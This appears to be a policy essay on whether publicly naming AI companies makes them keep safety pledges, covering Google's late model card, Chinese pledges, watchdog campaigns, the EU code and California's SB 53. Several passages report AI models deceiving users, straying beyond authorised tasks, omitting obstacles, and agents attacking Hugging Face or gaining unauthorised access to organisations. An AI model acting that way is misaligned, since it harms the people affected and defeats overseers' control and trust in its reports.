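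### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, also without a model card. Unlike xAI, it answered its critics and produced a report within weeks. The table draws on reporting by TIME and on the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What happened |
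|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, with no information on safety tests |
| 2 April | 8 | Google told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the model had no report because it was experimental |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reported that Google had apparently broken its promises |
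| 16 April | 22 | Google published a short model card with a "preview" version of the model |
| 28 April | 34 | Google published a 17-page version with results of specific tests |
| 29 August | 157 | 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments |

According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish reports on all significant new models. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and again at Seoul. Google's explanation for the missing report, that the model was experimental, was weak because the company had already offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

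Press coverage may have led Google to publish sooner. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product, had said that the model card would come with the production launch, but Google published one with the preview version, a week after Fortune's article. But Google had already been promising a report before the article appeared. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish its safety report for Deep Research, a tool released in February, so three weeks may simply be how long it takes to finish a report left until after launch. The coverage most likely led Google to publish a few weeks early something it meant to publish anyway.

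PauseAI's British branch organised the August letter. In it, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models "undergo rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute.

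Google didn't say in its reply when those checks took place. When asked further, it told TIME that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. It also named three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google had avoided the question about government testing in April, so the pressure did produce new information. The admission was also awkward, because the Seoul signers had promised to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

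Stein-Perlman disapproves of late safety reports but thought the letter was unfair. The Seoul signers had promised to report their models' capabilities publicly, but the text set no deadline, and neither did the similar promise to the White House. He argued that Google was among the three best companies at publishing test results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. He also argued that most of the risk comes from companies' internal use of their own models, so the public launch is a poor moment to demand information.

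The letter's defenders answered that a promise to report implies reporting in time to be useful, and that if Google had wanted two months, it could have said so when it signed. They also thought the delay mattered mainly as a sign that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before launch, which it had promised to do. TIME reports that PauseAI chose Google over companies with worse records because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Meta and xAI also already had poor reputations, while few people knew that Google had fallen short. Stein-Perlman then agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied.

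The defenders have the better case on the promise itself. A pledge that a company could keep by publishing a report five years later would be worthless. Still, there is a good argument for allowing about a month, because a company that must publish on launch day may rush its tests. Google was probably a more promising target than xAI. It had a good reputation to protect, and its critics included legislators in a country where many of its researchers work. In Tingley and Tomz's survey experiment, criticism also did the most damage to a government that had kept part of its promise. But if campaigners always choose the company most likely to listen, the worst companies will get less criticism than the mediocre ones.

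Disputes of this kind continued after the letter. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. When The Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied, then added that it had done further tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public had used a new model for seven days without a report, which is the same kind of lapse as before, though shorter than the earlier 22 days.

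### China's missing signatures

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so the others were holdouts. Seven months after the summit, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which closely resembles the Seoul text and repeats some of its wording. The signers promised to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up internal safety bodies.

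The Chinese government's wishes explain the pledge better than embarrassment over missing Seoul does, although embarrassment might have led the companies to do something similar. A think tank under the industry ministry announced the pledge, and an industry alliance that the ministry guides led the work. Recommendations from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 had become the basis for rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. A company that expected this to happen again had good reason to sign early, regardless of what foreigners thought of the company.

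The Chinese government also tends to launch a domestic version of an international initiative before joining it. In 2023 it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. Singer suggests that ideas with Chinese roots have more legitimacy in Chinese politics. A Western campaign to name the holdouts might have made signing harder, since a company that signed would have seemed to be giving in to foreign pressure.

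The domestic pledge also leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul text, which requires signers to set danger thresholds and decide what to do if a model crosses them. Its signers did promise more on data security and open-source models. Two more Chinese companies joined the Seoul list in February 2025, but METR found that December that none of the three Chinese signers had published a safety framework, while most of the other signers had. Getting holdouts to sign therefore achieved little here, at least in the first ten months.

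### Campaigns against two coding start-ups

In June 2024, The Midas Project began its first major campaign, targeting Cognition, the start-up that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Announcing The Midas Project*, Johnston (2024) complained that Cognition had told the public virtually nothing about safety, and called on it to publish a policy based on risk evaluations, as most leading developers had. Cognition had not answered the group's emails. Johnston asked supporters to sign a petition, post about Cognition on social media, and write to or phone people with influence over the company.

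Commenters on The Midas Project's announcement questioned the choice of Cognition as a target. They pointed out that Cognition built its agent on other companies' models, so a campaign against a developer of large models would address more of the risk. They also doubted that a company selling to other businesses would worry about public opinion. Johnston replied that a larger target takes more resources to beat, and that animal welfare groups had worked their way up from local restaurants to McDonald's. Those groups had also done well against catering companies, which sell to hospitals and universities, because losing one large contract hurts a caterer.

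Cognition responded by publishing an acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with the product. In a later version, *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), Cognition says it may monitor customers' use to enforce the rules. Campaigners had asked how the company would check that Devin was safe, but the policy gives obligations to users instead. Most software companies eventually publish such a policy, so Cognition might well have written it without the campaign.

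In a funding appeal in late 2024, The Midas Project admitted to a "weak track record from our first campaign" and suggested that companies may ignore such campaigns until they reach a critical mass. This explanation is plausible, since the group had started with less than $25,000 and one full-time employee, but it is hard to refute because any failure can be blamed on a campaign being too small.

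The group's other start-up target was Magic, which also builds AI that writes software. Magic did publish the right kind of document, an "AGI Readiness Policy", which METR counted among the published safety frameworks in March 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Magic's policy looks like a better result than Cognition's, but the group may not have caused it. The funding appeal credits the group with Cognition's policy and does not mention Magic, although a campaigner asking for money would normally mention a victory. Magic may instead have wanted to reassure recruits and investors, who could see that larger developers had such policies. It later signed the Seoul commitments, so it was probably fairly willing from the start.

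### Promises that the leaders rewrote

A company is harder to name as a laggard if it changes a promise before breaking it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

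This clause is reasonable in that OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help with a dangerous task if anyone can already get that help from a competitor's model. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for others. If five companies had such a clause, one release without safeguards could allow the other four to relax theirs. Naming the company responsible would then be unusually valuable, because if it restored its safeguards, the others would lose their excuse for relaxing theirs.

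OpenAI has also read its framework narrowly. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable at cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, but said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability, so on its own reading it could not reliably tell when the safeguards applied. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

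Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy had been stricter than its rivals' frameworks. As of May 2025, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic was promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Sarah Myers West, in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, described this as a promise to stop building its tools if it believed it could not control them.

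Anthropic's stated reason was competition, but Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, gave a less familiar one, the pressure it put on staff. If a model crossed a danger threshold, the policy would require a slowdown that could ruin the company commercially while its rivals carried on. Staff therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he saw it as a serious flaw in the policy.

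Karnofsky's argument suggests that naming companies to enforce their pledges could produce worse tests instead of more pauses. Suppose a test result is ambiguous, and a strict reading would force a delay that costs a company $1 billion. The company can delay, break its promise openly, or read the result generously. Naming discourages openly breaking the promise, but it does much less to deter a generous reading, which outsiders can rarely detect. A promise to publish the results, whatever they are, would relieve some of the pressure to read them generously, because an alarming result would cost the company less.

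Critics accept that the pressure was real. One of them, Gallagher, argues that the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and that someone other than the companies should set common standards and check that they are met. Gallagher also suspects Anthropic of minimising its obligations, since it had just written a thinner framework to satisfy California's new law. Karnofsky's point supports the critics on testing, because a company that faces overwhelming pressure to pass its own tests should not be the only one to mark them.

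In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the retreat. They argued that investors would not tolerate promises that got in the way of profit, so companies would discard them. Johnston thought this went too far, because a company that dropped a public promise would look like a hypocrite to its staff, customers and regulators, and might face claims that it had misled investors. Large organisations also find it hard to undo procedures once they have built teams around them.

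Events have mostly supported Hermle and Leicht. Anthropic's promise lasted about two and a half years, and dropping it seems to have done the company little harm. Critics named Anthropic widely, but its overall grade in the AI Safety Index hardly changed. Anthropic also explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires. Johnston was right that companies don't drop such promises casually, since Anthropic felt it had to give its reasons at length. It may also have kept the promise longer than it would have kept a private one.

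### The model that OpenAI held back

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, over safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

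Naming has not clearly produced this kind of costly decision anywhere else in AI, and no published criticism of GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have prompted this one. The tests were internal, so watchdogs could not have named OpenAI for failing them. Outside scrutiny could have played a part only by changing what OpenAI expected to happen if it released the model anyway.

A class action over the Hugging Face hack was already under way, and a second model that strayed beyond its authorised tasks would have been very hard for OpenAI to defend in court. OpenAI was also about to sign the White House accord, which it did the day after the Reuters report. And it would have struggled to sell an agent that deceives its users, so it might have shelved the model even without outside scrutiny.

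The company's own staff may have mattered more than its critics. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that its signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Johnston told Fortune that such agreement between bitter rivals was striking. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Jain signed too. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace the development of frontier models. After saying this publicly in July, its leaders would have looked foolish if they had released a model in October that had failed their own tests. But people who sign such a statement probably already hold those views and might have made the same decision without it.

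Two OpenAI decisions give some support to the view that the surrounding pressure mattered. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex although it was doubtful whether its framework allowed this. In September, after the hack, the lawsuit and the staff statement, it held a model back. But there is an important difference between the cases, because the February dispute was about whether a rule applied, while the September model had failed the company's tests.

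The delay may also have been short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and if it replaced GPT-6.1 in the schedule, OpenAI lost perhaps a month. That is still a much bigger sacrifice than publishing a model card. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but more often failed to mention obstacles in two other tests. OpenAI has since written, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders could check this if the company published how many releases it had delayed, for how long, and which test each model had failed.

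### Responses aimed at the critics

A company can also respond to naming by making it harder for people to name it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Journalists revealed this in May 2024. OpenAI then removed the clauses from future contracts and released most former employees from theirs, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

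This is probably the clearest success for public criticism in the AI industry. OpenAI quickly changed its practice, and a competitor made a similar change. But the conditions were unusually favorable. OpenAI gave up little by dropping the clauses, which had harmed its own current and former staff, people it could not easily replace or ignore. The threat to employees' shares also made the agreements legally risky, so OpenAI's lawyers may have wanted the change too.

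OpenAI responded more aggressively in 2025, when it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to The Midas Project and several other nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure. It sent them as part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, and said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the critics. Johnston denied that Musk had funded The Midas Project.

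OpenAI had some grounds for its suspicion, since Musk owned a competitor and was trying to block the restructuring. But by Johnston's account, the company also wanted to know which journalists, legislators' offices and former employees the group had talked to about the restructuring. OpenAI would not have needed all of that to find out who had paid for a campaign. Sources inside AI companies may be less willing to talk to a watchdog if they think a court could make it hand over their names.

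The subpoenas attracted more criticism, including from Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. They also gave The Midas Project more publicity. Johnston discussed them on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, along with the OpenAI Files, The Midas Project's investigation of the company. So it is not clear that OpenAI gained anything from the subpoenas, at least in the short run.

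For a small watchdog, though, legal costs can matter more than publicity. In late 2024 The Midas Project had about $50,000 in the bank, enough to pay a lawyer charging $500 an hour for 100 hours. Even before any company had sent the group a subpoena, some institutional funders had told it that its adversarial work carried too much legal and reputational risk for them. Funders who want small groups to keep naming large companies may therefore have to pay for lawyers as well as researchers.

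## Pledges backed by law

A company that breaks a purely voluntary pledge faces consequences only from its critics, customers and staff. The European Union and California now back AI safety promises with law, so a watchdog that publicly names a company may also help a regulator decide whom to investigate. An older study of factory pollution gives some idea of when public naming and legal backing together get companies to keep their word.

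### Factories that promised to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had promised to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel tested which of these plants later complied better.

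Plants were more likely to follow through on their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

In the three-option model, surveillance raises the chance that somebody exposes a broken promise, while a threat against companies that have promised nothing only makes refusing less attractive. This could explain why surveillance helped and threats did not. The result about threats may also reflect who volunteers, since a manager who promises to self-police before anyone has threatened the plant probably cared more about compliance to begin with.

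Under either explanation, an AI company that signs a pledge because a regulator is about to act is less likely to keep it than one that signs freely, and needs more checking afterwards.

### What signers of the EU's AI code gain

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce severe risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these requirements. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

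Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must meet the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signers can show that they obey the Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that its measures are adequate. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the code's, and warns that the company may get more requests for information.

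This changes the three-option model, because refusing no longer saves a company the whole cost of complying. At n = 6, c = 10 and pb = 12, the company refuses a purely voluntary pledge. If the law makes refusers spend 9 on an alternative way of complying, refusing costs 15 in total, so the company signs and complies. If the alternative costs only 3, refusing costs 9 in total, and the company still refuses.

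### Meta's refusal and xAI's single chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. It argued that the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said this "over-reach" would throttle the development of advanced models in Europe, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The complaint has some merit, since the code fills in details that the Act leaves open, and a company could reasonably prefer to settle them itself.

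xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright part "clearly over-reach". It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. For xAI, at least, the safety promises do not seem to have been the main obstacle.

In September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing, and xAI had not added the other two chapters. No well-known holdout had signed since the summer of 2025. The list had 28 full signers in April 2026, but eight little-known organisations then disappeared from it and one joined. The Commission may have removed organisations that don't develop general-purpose models, in which case the drop would be weak evidence that companies changed their minds.

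Meta did sign a different EU code in July 2026, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that Meta announced this on 28 July, five days before the corresponding duties took effect. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by early August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

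The two codes work in the same way. Both are voluntary, and each helps companies comply with a binding duty. The maximum fine for breaking either duty is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the size of the fine can't explain why Meta signed one code and refused the other.

The labelling code required less new work from Meta, which had been working on labels for AI-generated content since February 2024 and had already done some of what the code required. This is a better explanation than timing. The EU could not fine anyone over general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after Meta's refusal, but Meta still hadn't signed the first code a month after that date.

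### The first requests from Brussels

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order companies to take specific measures and, as a last resort, fine them. Meta's revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $225 billion and the maximum fine about $6.8 billion.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the code by then or complied with its three chapters another way. A company that ignores a request can get a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler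 leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not tell Euractiv which companies had received the requests. The Commission sent questions about security to only some developers because it had already been talking closely with others. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request.

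There is therefore no public sign that the AI Office has treated Meta worse for refusing the code. The companies Virkkunen identified in October, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the whole code. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

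Signing did not shield either company from questions, but this does not show that holdouts are safer. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention because their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI Office also has to choose where to start, because its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). That deadline applies to Meta's Llama 4 models of April 2025, but not to its later ones.

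### California's law against breaking your own framework

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

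The duty to have a framework applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of any such company's revenue. A company that would lose $1 billion by delaying a model could pay the maximum penalty 500 times and still save money by releasing it. The law probably influences companies more through lawsuits, bad publicity and the discomfort of their own lawyers than through the fine.

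Under SB 53, too, each company writes its own danger thresholds. It can change them if it publishes the new version with a justification. In effect, the law turns the main Seoul promise into a legal duty without making it stricter.

Even a small penalty seems to have mattered to xAI. Its December 2025 framework cites California's SB 53, which was about to take effect, and its first full framework appeared soon after the European duties began. Together, the two documents are better evidence that legal requirements mattered than either is alone. But the December document revised an existing framework, so SB 53 can explain only the revision.

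Anthropic's response is less encouraging. Before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher complained that the new document was thinner. Anthropic answered that the older policy would remain its voluntary standard and could go beyond what the law requires. If a company can be sued for breaking a document, its lawyers will normally want it to contain only what the company is sure it can do.

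The split probably leaves Anthropic's more ambitious promises without the backing that the law gives to a framework. That may have made little difference to the most important one, the commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. If that commitment had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing a new version and its reasons, which is roughly what it did with the voluntary policy.

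### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI defended its narrow reading of ambiguous wording in its safety framework.

OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable at cybersecurity partly as a precaution, writing in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI may still have had to apply the safeguards, since a company that decides to treat a model as dangerous should presumably do so throughout. But if a cautious classification creates duties that a company can be sued for neglecting, the law gives the company a reason to wait for definitive evidence next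 time. Regulators could weaken that incentive by checking the evidence behind low classifications as carefully as they check the safeguards for high ones.

No public enforcement action followed the accusation. The Midas Project made another in September, which Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the watchdog said the company had not done so for its new Astra models. This dispute should be easier to resolve than the February one, because anyone can check whether the assessments were published.

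By then the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating OpenAI, but over the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune had reported in July that critics thought the models involved had reached "critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework requires further safeguards before development continues. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading of the framework, the models had reached the critical level.

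California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. No court has yet tested these allegations.

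The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each person a company misled as a separate violation. If a court counted a million people, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. A company that breaks its safety promises could therefore face a much larger penalty under an ordinary law against deceiving the public than under SB 53, which was written for AI.

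It could also apply to promises a company made outside its framework, such as a statement on its website or a signed pledge. That makes it useful to watchdogs, who can keep a record of what a company told the public and when. But it may also lead companies to say less about safety in public.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), which it had previously opposed. OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking cooperative while the state investigated it. It may also have preferred a rule that binds its rivals too, rather than a promise that binds only itself.

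### Removal rates under the EU's hate-speech code

AI laws are new, so social media provides a longer record of pledges backed by law. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove it where necessary. The Commission then arranged regular tests in which campaign groups across Europe spent several weeks reporting posts they considered illegal and recording what each platform did. It named each platform in the published results.

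| Test period | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | All platforms tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 28% | 49% | 19% | 28% |
| Spring 2017 | 67% | 66% | 37% | 59% |
| Late 2017 | 80% | 75% | 46% | 70% |
| Late 2018 | 82% | 85% | 44% | 72% |
| Late 2019 | 88% | 80% | 36% | 71% |
| Spring 2021 | 70% | 59% | 50% | 63% |
| Spring 2022 | 69% | 90% | 45% | 64% |

The share of reported posts that platforms removed more than doubled within about a year of the first results. This was a change in the platforms' actual conduct, and it was faster progress than most pledge programmes have made. But the Commission had also warned that it might legislate if the companies did not speed up, and in June 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to remove illegal posts. The removal rates do not show how much of the increase came from publishing the results and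 how much came from this legal pressure.

Twitter's record is a reason to doubt that either was enough. It had the lowest rate of the three in every round, even though it faced the same legal threats as Facebook. Between late 2017 and late 2019, with the German fines fully in force, its rate fell by 10 percentage points. Perhaps its managers cared more about free speech, or it had less money to spend on moderators.

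Not all of the gains elsewhere lasted. Facebook's removal rate fell by 18 percentage points between late 2019 and spring 2021. The percentages are also an imperfect measure, because campaigners chose which posts to report, and some of the posts a platform left up may have been legal. A platform could have reached 100% by deleting everything the campaigners reported. Groups that grade AI companies face a similar problem if they reward a company for every model it delays, regardless of what the tests found.

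### Naming as a way to alert a regulator

Naming may work mainly by alerting someone who can punish the company. The Chinese pollution experiment supports this idea, since public complaints that tagged the regulator worked much better than private ones. The timing of xAI's frameworks also supports it.

California's experience fits the theory less well. SB 53 lets only the attorney general sue, so The Midas Project can bring about a penalty only by persuading that office. Its February accusation led to no public action in the five months before the hack, but an investigation began within weeks of the hack. The accusation was about the meaning of an ambiguous sentence, and nobody had been hurt, so a prosecutor with limited staff could sensibly have waited for a stronger case. But if attorneys general act only after serious harm, they will give watchdogs little help in enforcing promises meant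 to prevent it.

The accusations may still have mattered indirectly by giving investigators a list of promises to check, though this is hard to know from outside. Helping investigators this way could work better in Europe, where the AI Office has opened tools for complaints and whistleblower reports and promises to keep them confidential. Based on the Chinese evidence, a watchdog that uses such a tool should also publish its complaint.

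Publicly naming a company can also work without a regulator, as it did with OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses, which harmed the company's own staff. But a regulator is probably critics' most useful ally when a promise protects outsiders rather than employees or customers.

### Whether companies promise less when a law backs the promise

If breaking a promise can lead to a fine, a company has a reason to promise less. Twitter is the clearest example. In February 2023 the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's first report under a strengthened code on disinformation, which contained far less information than other companies' reports. Twitter left the code that May, three months before the EU's Digital Services Act began to bind the largest platforms. The three-option model predicts this when scrutiny of signers rises but the penalty for refusing does not. But Elon Musk had bought Twitter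 in October 2022 and already cut much of its staff, so it might have left anyway.

Google withdrew more selectively. In January 2025, as the Commission prepared to make the disinformation code a recognised standard under the Digital Services Act, Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from all the code's fact-checking commitments. Google had not changed owners, and the timing suggests that the code's legal status played some part, though political opinion in America had also turned against fact-checking that month.

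AI companies show a similar pattern. Meta and xAI both signed the White House accord of September 2026, which Duball describes as part of a self-regulatory approach, but Meta refused to sign the EU code and xAI signed only one chapter. Of the accord's other four signers, three have signed the whole EU code and Nvidia has signed none of it. The accord is also much shorter and vaguer than the code, so some of the difference may come from the commitments themselves rather than the law.

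However, several of the leading developers accepted a detailed code backed by a law when they could have tried to comply with that law another way. SB 53 also raised the minimum, because it requires every developer it covers to have a framework, and some of the Seoul signers had chosen not to have one.

A smaller promise can also achieve more if the company keeps more of it. Suppose a company voluntarily promises ten safety tests per model and runs three. If a law led it to promise only five but made it run four, the public would get one more test. Anthropic's thinner framework would be an improvement if it made the company do something it would otherwise have skipped, but a loss if it only let the company stop doing what the framework no longer covers.

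Twitter also remained subject to the law after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, as Twitter is now called, €120 million under the Digital Services Act for misleading users with its blue checkmarks and for failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern the code, and the Act applied to X whether or not it signed anything, whereas a company that leaves a purely voluntary pledge has no further obligations under it. Legislators who want to keep companies from promising less can therefore set the minimum in law, including which tests a company must run and what it must publish, and use the voluntary code only for the details of how to do it.
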